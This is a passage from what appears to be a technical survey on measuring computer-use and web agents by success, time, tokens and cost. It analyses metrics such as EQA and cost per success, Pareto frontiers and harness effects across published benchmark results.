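Each solved task adds a strip to the area, and a task solved earlier adds a longer strip. With $C$ as the set of solved tasks and $u_i$ as the share of the budget used when the agent finishes task $i$, the area is

$$\mathrm{EQA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C}(1-u_i)$$

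In the example this is (0.9 + 0.5)/4, or 0.35.

The score depends on the order of the tasks. The same four attempts score 0.15 if the two failures come first, followed by the 6-step success and then the 4-step one, and 0.41 in the reverse order. Agents that attempt the tasks in the same order are easier to compare, but one that happens to solve early tasks still has an advantage over one that solves the same number of later tasks.

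Wang and colleagues also describe another calculation, which cuts off every attempt at a series of step limits and counts how many tasks the agent has solved at each. This amounts to replacing $u_i$ with $a_i/L$, the share of a single task's limit that the agent used. The order of the tasks no longer affects the score, which is 0.25 for the example. An agent that solves every task on its last permitted step scores zero with this calculation but about 0.5 with the cumulative one.

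The published results fit the cumulative definition better. Claude 3.7's EQA was 0.50 times its success rate with a 15-step limit and 0.55 times its success rate with a 50-step limit. If the scores came from cutting off each attempt separately, Claude's successes would have averaged 7.5 steps with the shorter limit and about 22 with the longer one. But the longer limit raised its success rate only from 6.8% to 8.0%. If Claude solved the original tasks as quickly as before and used all 50 steps on each additional success, its average would still be under 14 steps.

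Under the cumulative definition, those ratios are easy to explain. When successes are spread evenly through the list, the average success comes halfway through the agent's spending, so the ratio is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{EQA}}{\mathrm{SR}} \approx 1 - \frac{\bar{a}}{2L}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average number of steps over all attempts, including failures. Claude would have used about 15 steps per task with the first limit and 45 with the second, which is plausible for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time and often runs until the benchmark stops it.

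### How the step limit changes the area

Because EQA measures steps as a share of the budget, raising the step limit can raise an agent's score even if the agent performs no better. In the four-task example, suppose the limit is 20 steps instead of 10 and the agent fails the same two tasks after 20 steps each. It solves the other two in the same number of steps as before and takes 20 more steps in total on the failed tasks, yet its score rises from 0.35 to 0.39.

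The next table shows results on the single-application tasks under both limits. In two of the systems, GPT-4o plans the actions and a smaller model finds the coordinates.

| Agent | Success, 15 steps | EQA, 15 steps | Success, 50 steps | EQA, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 23.3% | 14.3% | 25.3% | 19.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.2% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B | 19.4% | 11.9% | 25.1% | 17.5% |
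| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.9% | 11.2% | 26.6% | 18.7% |

GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the lowest EQA of the four at 15 steps and the second-highest at 50. At 50 steps it completes more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO but has a lower EQA, so the agent with the highest EQA does not have the highest success rate.

For UI-TARS-72B-DPO, the higher step limit raised the success rate by 2.1 points and EQA by 5.3, so the ratio of EQA to success rate rose from 0.62 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues call this the strongest efficiency profile and suggest that training on human preferences produced it. But the higher ratio isn't evidence of greater efficiency. The approximation above implies that the agent used about 11 steps per task under the lower limit and 23 under the higher one, so the ratio rose because the limit more than tripled while the number of steps only doubled.

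Wang and colleagues tested whether EQA depends on how finely they sample the curve. GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 18.1% with 21 points, 18.5% with 51, and 18.7% with both 101 and 201, so their default of 101 points is enough. They kept the step limit fixed in this test.

They also suggest training agents to improve EQA directly by penalizing unnecessary actions. A developer who did this would want the order-independent version, because in the cumulative version the penalty for a wasted step depends on how many successes come later in the list.

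EQA can help compare agents on a benchmark that has no human references, provided the agents run the same tasks in the same order under the same limit. The order-independent curve is more useful than the area under it, because a reader with a budget of 20 steps per task can look up the success rate at 20 steps.

### Cost per success

Cost per success doesn't need a human reference or a step limit in its formula. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of tasks completed. If attempt $i$ costs $c_i$, this equals the mean cost divided by the success rate:

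$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i y_i} = \frac{\bar{c}}{\mathrm{SR}}$$

The cost can be in dollars, tokens or seconds. In the VenusBench-Mobile results from the section on tokens, MAI-UI-8B wrote more output tokens in total than GUI-Owl-7B, but it completed 19 tasks, compared with 10. It therefore used fewer tokens per completed task (about 31,700, compared with 37,400 for GUI-Owl-7B).

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for evaluating language models, uses the same ratio for a single problem. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a user who keeps trying pays for one attempt and, with probability $1-p$, has to start again. The expected total $E$ therefore satisfies

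$$E = c + (1-p)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{c}{p}$$

An agent that costs $1 and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success on average. If $p$ is zero, the cost is infinite.

This derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can tell when one has failed. If a failed attempt changed something, the user also has to restore the starting state before trying again. That is easy on a virtual machine but harder after the agent has emailed a customer or placed an order.

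Assuming that attempts are independent is a particular problem when the success rate comes from a whole benchmark. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt, always solves the same five of ten tasks and never solves the others. Its cost per success is $2, which is correct for the test run. But retrying won't solve any of the other five tasks, however much the user spends. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this case in its repeated attempts at OSWorld tasks.

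Less extreme differences between tasks matter too. If one task has a 90% chance of success and another a 10% chance, the benchmark's average success rate is 50% and the cost per success is again $2. Retrying each task until it succeeds costs an average of $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, which averages $5.56 per task. The benchmark's cost per success underestimates the cost of completing every task because the easy tasks supply most of the successes.

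### When a weak agent wins

Cost per success stays the same when cost and success rate change by the same factor, so an agent that completes 80% of its tasks at $8 per attempt ties with one that completes 10% at $1. The published results for *OSWorld 2.0* illustrate this. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates and costs.

| Configuration | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Failures per success |
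|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | 4.6% | $2.4 | $52 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | $33.6 | $185 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | $25.5 | $196 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | $72.4 | $351 | 3.9 |

MiniMax M3 has by far the lowest cost per success, although it fails more than 95% of the time. Opus 4.8 has the highest success rate but ranks last. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because it is based on about five completed tasks out of 108. The 95% interval for its success rate is roughly 2% to 10%, which corresponds to about $23 to $120 per success.

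The ranking takes no account of the work of finding the successes. If a person has to check every attempt at a cost of $d$, the cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c+d}{p}$$

MiniMax is cheaper per success than Opus 4.7 only when a check costs less than about $8. At $10 per check, MiniMax costs about $270 per success and Opus 4.7 costs about $240. Checking one of these long workflows could easily cost more than $8. Retries also take time, since MiniMax uses 327 turns per attempt and needs about 7,100 turns for each success, compared with 500 for Opus 4.8.

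Cost per success is most useful for large batches of similar tasks with a reliable automatic check, where failures do no harm and it doesn't matter which tasks get done. Converting thousands of files might qualify. The measure doesn't suit a user who has one expense claim to file and wants it done today.

For a single attempt at each task, the net value $pV - c$ from the start of this section is a better guide. With the average figures in the table and no checking cost, none of the four is worth running if a completed task is worth less than about $52. MiniMax M3 is the best choice between about $52 and $229, Opus 4.7 between about $229 and $1,620, and Opus 4.8 above that.

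## How the order of agents changes with the measure

Every combined score in the previous section depends on a decision about how much success a saving in steps, time or tokens is worth. Discarding only the agents that some other agent matches or beats on every measure avoids that decision, but it usually leaves several agents instead of one winner.

### Building a Pareto frontier

Configuration A dominates configuration B if A is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With success rate $p$, time $t$ and tokens $k$, A dominates B when

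$$p_A \ge p_B, \qquad t_A \le t_B, \qquad k_A \le k_B$$

and at least one of the three is a strict inequality. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates.

Zhao and colleagues tested six agents on the phone benchmark MAS-Bench, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them, MAS-MobileAgent and MAS-T3A, are MobileAgentV2 and T3A with the benchmark's ready-made shortcuts added.

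| Agent | Success rate | Time per task | Tokens per task | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-MobileAgent | 63.3% | 952 s | 131,000 | – |
| MAS-T3A | 55.4% | 149 s | 341,400 | – |
| M3A | 50.3% | 267 s | 200,500 | – |
| T3A | 45.3% | 178 s | 440,900 | MAS-T3A |
| MobileAgentV2 | 35.2% | 1,365 s | 156,400 | MAS-MobileAgent |
| MobileAgent-E | 25.9% | 463 s | 87,800 | – |

When the agents are sorted by success rate, each one needs to be compared only with those above it, because an agent that completes fewer tasks can't dominate one that completes more. MAS-MobileAgent has the highest success rate, so no agent dominates it. MAS-T3A is also undominated because it is six times as fast as MAS-MobileAgent. So is M3A, which is faster than MAS-MobileAgent and uses fewer tokens than MAS-T3A. T3A and MobileAgentV2 are dominated because their versions with shortcuts beat them on all three measures.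 MobileAgent-E is undominated because it uses the fewest tokens, although it completes the fewest tasks and many of its runs end early.

M3A comes third on success, third on time and fourth on tokens. MAS-T3A dominates it on success and time alone, and MAS-MobileAgent dominates it on success and tokens alone. M3A is still on the frontier because no single agent beats it on all three measures, and it would suit someone who can't wait 16 minutes for a task or pay for 341,000 tokens. Each added measure gives an agent another way to stay on the frontier, so with enough measures nearly every agent can be on it.

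The frontier also depends on which agents were tested. Without the two MAS agents, none of the other four would dominate another, so all four, including T3A and MobileAgentV2, would be on the frontier.

The two fastest agents in the table use the most tokens. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024 with agents running on GPT-4o. T3A, which reads each screen as a structured text description, used 19,700 prompt tokens per step on English tasks, compared with 11,200 for MobileAgentV2. But MobileAgentV2 took almost six times as long per step, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its complicated system for interpreting screenshots.

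### Short desktop tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues published the largest current comparison in September 2026. They ran 56 configurations on 50 OSWorld tasks and recorded the partial score and time of each, and the cost of all but two MiniMax M3 configurations. Of the 54 with a recorded cost, eight are on the frontier as defined above.

| Configuration | Score | Time | Cost | On the frontier for score and time | On the frontier for score and cost |
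|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | 126.8 s | $0.708 | yes | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127.1 s | $0.108 | no | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 89.5 s | $0.531 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 85.9 s | $0.390 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | 160.5 s | $0.029 | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 75.6% | 118.9 s | $0.019 | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 65.8% | 100.1 s | $0.319 | no | no |
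| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 73.6 s | $0.011 | yes | yes |

The configurations rank very differently by score, time and cost. Luna at low effort is the fastest and cheapest, but 47 of the other 55 configurations score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and Astra at xhigh effort tie for the highest score, though Gemini costs 11 cents per task and Astra costs 71. Astra stays on the frontier only because it was 0.3 seconds faster than Gemini.

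GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort is on the frontier for the same reason as M3A, and few people would choose it. It scored four points more than Luna at low effort and cost 29 times as much.

Aggarwal and colleagues point out that agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in speed. Kimi K3 at maximum effort and Astra at high effort both scored 89.6%, but Kimi took 4.4 times as long per task (444 seconds versus 101) and wrote 6.6 times as many tokens, yet cost 21% less. Astra therefore ranks ahead of Kimi by time or tokens, but behind it by cost. Neither is on the frontier, because Gemini at low effort beats Kimi on all three measures and Astra at low effort beats Astra at high effort.

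No open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is on the frontier for score and time or for score and cost. But the open-weight model Kimi K3, at low effort, is on the frontier for score and turns, because it used 5.7 turns with actions per task, the fewest of all 56 configurations. Each of those turns took about 26 seconds, compared with 15 for Astra at low effort.

Small differences between neighbors on these frontiers mean little unless both were run several times. Astra's low setting, for example, was averaged over five runs. Four of them scored 91.6% in 90 to 92 seconds, and if any one of these had been the only run, Astra's xhigh setting would have dropped off the frontier, because it got the same score more slowly and at a higher cost. The other run scored 87.6% in 86.1 seconds. If that had been the only run, Astra's low setting would have dropped off instead, because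 Claude Opus 5 got about the same score in slightly less time and at a lower cost.

The costs cover only calls to the model. Dong and colleagues want reported costs to include tools, verification and the machine the agent works on. Counting the machine would take away some of the advantage of slow, cheap agents. At 50 cents an hour, a virtual machine would add about 1 cent to Luna's 74-second task, roughly doubling its cost, and 6 cents to Kimi's 444-second task.

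### Longer tasks

On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues found a different frontier. Eight of the 19 configurations with recorded costs are on it: GPT-6 Astra at all four effort settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash at all three, and Muse Spark 1.3 at minimal effort. Only Gemini at low effort and Astra at low and xhigh effort are on the frontiers of both benchmarks, although Luna and Sol were included only in the OSWorld comparison.

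Claude Opus 5 at low effort fell the furthest between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. It was the second-fastest configuration on OSWorld, but on OSWorld 2.0 it was the most expensive of the 19, at $10.01 per task, and every Astra setting beat it on score, time and cost. Gemini at low effort and Astra at xhigh effort, which had tied on the short tasks, scored 35.3% and 76.9%. Gemini at medium effort scored 59.9% in 2,052 seconds for $2.92 per task, while Astra at high effort scored 75.0% in 914 seconds for $7.39.

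A configuration on the frontier can still be poor value. Raising Gemini's effort from medium to high added 0.2 points but took 49% more time and cost 72% more. Full credit on one of the 52 tasks is worth 1.9 points, so the gain was about a tenth of the credit for one task. Raising Astra's effort from high to xhigh added 1.9 points, took 35% more time and cost 11% more, which may be worthwhile if the gain is real.

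Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Astra on MyPCBench, which tests personal computer use with a fictional user's accounts and files, and on CUA-World, which has long tasks in professional software. The last column lists the settings that another Astra setting dominates on score, time and cost.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest score | Dominated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 50 | xhigh, 91.6% | medium, high |
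| OSWorld 2.0 | 52 | xhigh, 76.9% | none |
| MyPCBench | 38 | xhigh, 93.6% | high |
| CUA-World | 26 | high, 94.2% | xhigh |

On CUA-World, xhigh effort scored 93.0%, slightly less than high effort, and took 37% longer and cost 36% more. Low effort is the only setting that no other dominates on any of the four benchmarks. With so few tasks, repeating the runs could easily change some of these entries, but a developer who chose an effort setting from one benchmark would still have weak grounds for using it on another.

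### One model in two harnesses

The effect of the harness is clearest with GPT-5.6 Luna, which Aggarwal and colleagues ran both in a simple loop that calls the model directly and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All the frontier entries for Luna above use direct calls.

| Effort | Direct: score | Direct: time | Direct: cost | Codex: score | Codex: time | Codex: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
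| Low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.011 | 75.6% | 145 s | $0.025 |
| Medium | 75.6% | 119 s | $0.019 | 67.6% | 189 s | $0.035 |
| High | 81.6% | 161 s | $0.029 | 79.6% | 325 s | $0.076 |

At low effort, Codex scored 14 points higher than direct calls but took twice as long. At medium and high effort, direct calls were better on all three measures. Whether Codex appears to make Luna more capable therefore depends on which effort setting is tested.

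Luna with direct calls at medium effort got the same score as Codex at low effort, but was faster and cost less. Every Codex configuration in the table therefore has a direct one that dominates it, so none is on the frontier. Codex's score drops eight points between low and medium effort, but that is only four tasks out of 50 and may be partly chance.

Across the six configurations, Luna's score ranges from 62% to 82% and its time from 74 to 325 seconds. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, cites similar results from HarnessTax, a study in which the cost of running the same model differed substantially between harnesses even when success rates were close.

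### Whether fewer tasks give the same frontier

Testing many configurations is expensive. Running GPT-5.4 on the long version of CUA-World costs about $4,000, so Aggarwal and colleagues use a subset of each benchmark. For OSWorld, they described each of 295 tasks by nine agents' partial scores and whether each agent completed it. They then searched for a small set of tasks with a similar spread of results.

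To check that the subset ranks agents in the same order as the full set, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If agent $i$'s ranks in two orders differ by $d_i$, the correlation for $n$ agents without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Each of the nine agents was tested on tasks chosen from the results of the other eight. With 50 tasks, the correlation for partial scores was 0.983, which is the value that swapping two neighboring agents in a ranking of nine would give.

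The 50-task subset was less reliable for the frontier of score and time. On all 295 tasks, three of the nine configurations were on this frontier. Using the 50-task subset to estimate the frontier identified two of them and no others. The subset agreed with the full set about whether one configuration dominated the other in 33 of the 36 pairs (91.7%).

This is a reasonable result for a method that ignores time. It treats two tasks that every agent completes as identical, even if one takes 20 seconds and the other ten minutes. The chosen tasks make up 17% of the full set but only 15% of the recorded time, so they are about 11% shorter than average. The check also covers only nine configurations and doesn't include cost. A subset chosen by success results can therefore identify most of a speed frontier, but a configuration that just misses the frontier on 50 tasks might be on it for the full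 set.

### Tokens, turns and tool calls on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* records enough data to rank the same nine agent configurations by several measures. In the table, rank 1 means the most completed tasks or the lowest use of a resource. A tool call is one request from the model to the computer. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with completion, calculated from the published figures and corrected for ties.

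| Configuration | Completed tasks | Cost | Output tokens | Turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
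| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | 7= | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Kimi 2.6, one action per turn | 7= | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, one action per turn | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank correlation with completion | | −0.94 | −0.78 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Opus 4.8 writes more tokens than any other model, but with batching it takes the second-fewest turns, after GPT-5.5. It made 482 tool calls per task in 103 turns, or nearly five per turn, so its runs look efficient if the benchmark counts turns but wasteful if it counts tool calls.

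*OSWorld 2.0* argues that turns matter in live use because each one adds a delay and another chance for the screen to change. The frontier for completion and turns consists only of Opus 4.8 with batching and GPT-5.5. The frontier for completion and cost has five members, including MiniMax M3, which ranks last of all the agents on turns.

Ranking the agents from fewest to most tokens almost reverses their order by completion. Each extra percentage point of completion also takes more tokens toward the top of the completion ranking. GPT-5.5 used about 2,900 output tokens per percentage point. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 with batching added about 22,000 tokens per extra point, and moving from there to Opus 4.8 added about 31,000. These rates are rough because the differences in completion are small for a test of 108 tasks.

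### Web agents and a stricter frontier

Researchers plotted success against cost before these GUI benchmarks did. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor, Stroebl and three colleagues, argued that ranking agents by accuracy alone had encouraged needlessly complex and expensive designs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, compared nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, science, customer service and web browsing. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

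On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of accuracy and cost. The most expensive model run on a benchmark was on that benchmark's frontier in only one of nine cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on seven of the nine frontiers. Measuring tokens instead of dollars put Claude Opus 4.1 on three of eight frontiers rather than one. Price changes can also alter the frontier when the agents stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

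Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter test than dominance and keep on the frontier only the agents that no mixture of two others can beat (the convex hull). A mixture sends a random share of tasks to one agent and the rest to another, so its average accuracy and cost fall on a straight line between the two.

A leaderboard page for *Online Mind2Web*, a benchmark that sends agents to live websites, lists 22 runs with the total cost of each. OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort, in a harness called SeeAct, completed 31.7% of the tasks for $162. No other run completed at least as many tasks for the same cost or less. But the same leaderboard's page on *SeeAct* marks this run as off the frontier. Giving 95% of the tasks to GPT-5 in SeeAct ($171, 42.3%) and 5% to Gemini 2.0 Flash in a harness called Browser-Use ($9, 29.0%) would cost about the same as o4-mini and complete about 41.6%.

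The same reasoning explains why GPT-5.5 was never the best choice in the previous section's net-value calculation for OSWorld 2.0, whatever a completed task was worth, even though no configuration dominates it on completion and cost. A score that subtracts cost from the value of success can only choose agents on the convex hull. GPT-5.5 is below the hull because sending 74% of the tasks to Opus 4.7 and 26% to MiniMax M3 would cost the same, about $25.50 per task, and complete 14.7% instead of 13.0%.

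How much this loses depends on the data. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) examined ways of assigning language models to the roles in a workflow. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, a score of this kind could select only 6 of the 15 configurations on the true frontier. The other nine added almost nothing to the area under the frontier, though one was noticeably far from all six. Mixing agents makes sense for someone with thousands of similar tasks, but someone with a single task gets one agent's result rather than an average, so plain dominance is the better test for them.

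The web results also show how strongly the harness affects the order of models.

| Model | SeeAct: accuracy | SeeAct: total cost | Browser-Use: accuracy | Browser-Use: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
| o3, medium effort | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |
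| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | 38.3% | $926 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | $5 | 29.0% | $9 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy of the ten SeeAct runs but ranks seventh of the twelve Browser-Use runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models, except GPT-4.1, did better with SeeAct. They also note that Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct, though their accuracy differed by only two points.

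That ratio is now uncertain because the leaderboard's maintainers reported on October 5, 2026, that their software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the costs of the affected models. They have not yet corrected the figures. Depending on which of the two runs this affected, the true ratio could be as low as about 5 or as high as about 18. The frontier could also change. If the software double-counted o3 but not GPT-5, o3 in SeeAct cost about $129, and GPT-5 would no longer dominate it. The figures also leave out savings from caching.

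### Phone agents in 2024

Chen and colleagues published one of the first comparisons of phone agents to report success, steps, time and money together. All seven agents below used GPT-4o on 150 English tasks. The numbers in parentheses are ranks.

| Agent | Success rate | Step ratio on successes | Seconds per step | Dollars per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 64.0% (1) | 0.92 (1) | 19.3 (2) | 0.092 (6) |
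| T3A | 48.7% (2) | 1.04 (2) | 9.6 (1) | 0.116 (7) |
| MobileAgentV2 | 43.3% (3) | 1.05 (3) | 56.1 (7) | 0.067 (5) |
| SeeAct | 39.3% (4) | 1.60 (7) | 41.2 (6) | 0.046 (3) |
| MobileAgent | 38.7% (5) | 1.24 (5) | 27.1 (4) | 0.053 (4) |
| AppAgent | 34.0% (6) | 1.33 (6) | 26.5 (3) | 0.014 (2) |
| AutoDroid | 32.7% (7) | 1.10 (4) | 34.0 (5) | 0.008 (1) |

The rank correlation with success is about 0.68 for the step ratio, 0.36 for speed per step and −0.93 for cheapness per step. With seven agents, a correlation must be at least about 0.79 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the only good evidence of a relationship is that more successful agents tended to cost more per step. Chen and colleagues attribute the high cost of M3A and T3A to the long descriptions of screen elements in their prompts, and AutoDroid's low cost to its text-based input.

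Costs per step could mislead if the cheap agents needed many more steps. Multiplying each agent's cost and time per step by its step ratio gives a rough cost and time for each step in the human demonstration. The correlation for low cost is still −0.93, and the correlation for speed rises only to 0.43, so the extra steps don't explain the pattern.

All seven agents are on the frontier for success, time per step and cost per step. M3A dominates T3A on success and cost per step, but T3A stays on the frontier because it is the fastest per step. A buyer could see from this frontier that every agent involves some compromise, but couldn't rule any out.

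The newer results show the same pattern, but more weakly. Across Aggarwal and colleagues' configurations on OSWorld 2.0, score has a rank correlation of about 0.50 with speed and 0.57 with cost. Many of these configurations are the same model at different effort settings, so they are not independent tests of the relationship.

### Where the orders agree

The number of configurations on a frontier shows how much the measures conflict, but only in comparison with what chance would produce. Suppose three measures are completely unrelated and have no ties. If the configurations are sorted by one measure, the $i$-th can stay on the frontier only if none of those above it beats it on both of the others. The probability of that is $H_i/i$, where $H_i = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$, so the expected number on the frontier is

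$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{H_i}{i}$$

| Comparison | Configurations | On the frontier | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents | 6 | 4 | 3.7 |
| SPA-Bench, GPT-4o agents | 7 | 7 | 4.1 |
| OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues | 54 | 8 | 11.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues | 19 | 8 | 7.1 |

Chen and colleagues' SPA-Bench has more agents on its frontier than it would if its measures were unrelated, because ranking the agents by cost nearly reverses their ranking by success. OSWorld has fewer than unrelated measures would give, so its measures partly agree. GPT-5.6 Luna with direct calls at high effort costs 3 cents per task and beats or matches 30 of the other 53 priced configurations on score, time and cost, so a buyer comparing it with any of those 30 doesn't need to decide which measure matters most.

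The most successful agents can also be the fastest, even when they aren't the cheapest. On OSWorld 2.0, the four Astra configurations have the four highest scores and the four shortest times. In Chen and colleagues' results, M3A, T3A and MobileAgentV2 are the top three, in the same order, on both success and step ratio.

The more accurate agent is sometimes also the cheaper one. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, which covers time-consuming web research, o3 at medium effort leads with 38.8% accuracy at a total cost of $15. GPT-5 at medium effort is second with 35.2% at $42. Even if the software had counted GPT-5's cost twice, GPT-5 would still cost more. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so o3's lead in accuracy amounts to little more than one task.

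The order of agents can also change with the choice of tasks, even when success is the only measure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that manage customer records through software tools instead of a screen. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks first of 16 on five of six success measures, including success on all scored tasks. On customer-support tasks it ranks third, behind Muse Glimmer 30B in first place and Claude Opus 5 in second. Muse Glimmer 30B ranks twelfth on all tasks. Three of the 16 runs tie on strict success at 81.26% but differ on at least one other measure, such as success on hard tasks or cost per success.

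## When one ranking is enough and how to choose otherwise

The argument against ranking agents by a single measure has four premises:

1. Users care about more than one quantity, such as success, time and money.
2. Agents differ on these quantities.
3. Agents rank in a different order on one quantity than on another.
4. No fixed exchange rate between the quantities suits every user.

If all four premises are true, any single ranking will mislead some users. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and for some users the objections are correct.

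### What people prefer when they watch agents work

Users may care only about success. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which agents people prefer on computer tasks they wrote themselves. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines. The person then watched both recordings, chose the better agent or declared a tie, and judged whether each agent had done the task correctly. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

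Wang and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If agents A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, A's expected share of the votes between them is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means that people prefer A about 64% of the time. The table shows seven of the 12 agents.

| Agent | Elo rating | Judged correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
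| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| OpenAI Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% | 377 |

People's preferences depended mainly on correctness. Across all 12 agents, the rank correlation between the ratings and the share of correct attempts is about 0.96. When both agents completed the task correctly, people did not consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or responded faster. This is good evidence that people don't mind how many steps an agent takes.

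It is much weaker evidence about time and money. The voters didn't pay for the model calls, and they watched synchronized replays, so a slow agent may not have kept them waiting for work they needed. They also responded to how many questions an agent asked the user, which a success rate leaves out. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

The ranking also differed from those on benchmarks with fixed tasks. CoAct-1, which can write code and call tools, had a leading reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified but came fifth here. It was competitive on technical tasks but often chose the wrong tool on general ones. Its successful attempts averaged about three steps, so a ranking by steps would have made it look better. Its rating is less certain than most because it received only 110 votes.

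Part of the difference comes from the tasks. The users' instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details. When Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently on the two groups. Someone who cares only about success can therefore use one ranking, provided the benchmark's tasks resemble their own.

### Cost differences and falling prices

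Falling prices don't remove every difference in cost, so they are only a partial objection to the second premise. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. LATS, an elaborate agent, was about as accurate as a simple strategy that retried failed attempts with a little more randomness each time, but it cost over 50 times as much. Most or all of the cost of each came from calls to GPT-4, so a cut in GPT-4's price would have lowered both bills and left the ratio almost unchanged.

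Costs do go out of date quickly from one model to the next. In June 2026, the most successful configuration on *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $72.40 per task. In September, Aggarwal and colleagues got a higher partial score from GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort for $8.18. The nearly ninefold difference is approximate because the tasks and harness weren't quite the same, but a buyer still relying on June's figure would have greatly overestimated the cost.

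Whether to compare agents by dollar cost depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers comparing models should not use dollar costs, because scientific measurements shouldn't change when a provider changes its prices. A company choosing a product, however, needs to know current prices, including any recent cuts.

### More measures, more ways to mislead

Noise or selective reporting can also make agents rank differently on different measures, which is the third premise. If a tester compares two equally good agents on five independent measures, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Developers can also choose the measure that favors their product.

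Kapoor and colleagues describe a chart that the AI company Mistral used to promote a model. The chart used active parameters, the part of a model that runs for each token, as a stand-in for cost. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it.

GUI benchmarks offer similar choices. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 on *OSWorld 2.0* at two effort settings. Medium effort completed 9.3% of the tasks and maximum effort 8.3%, a difference of one task. On partial credit, maximum effort scored 41.5% and medium effort 33.9%. Someone promoting either setting could quote the measure that favors it.

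A developer can still manipulate a ranking that reports only success by allowing more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries, and to over 30% with a million. In a ranking without costs, the gain from retries would look like a better model. Naming the main measure before the test and publishing the others alongside it protects against manipulation better than leaving the others out.

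### Who sets the exchange rate

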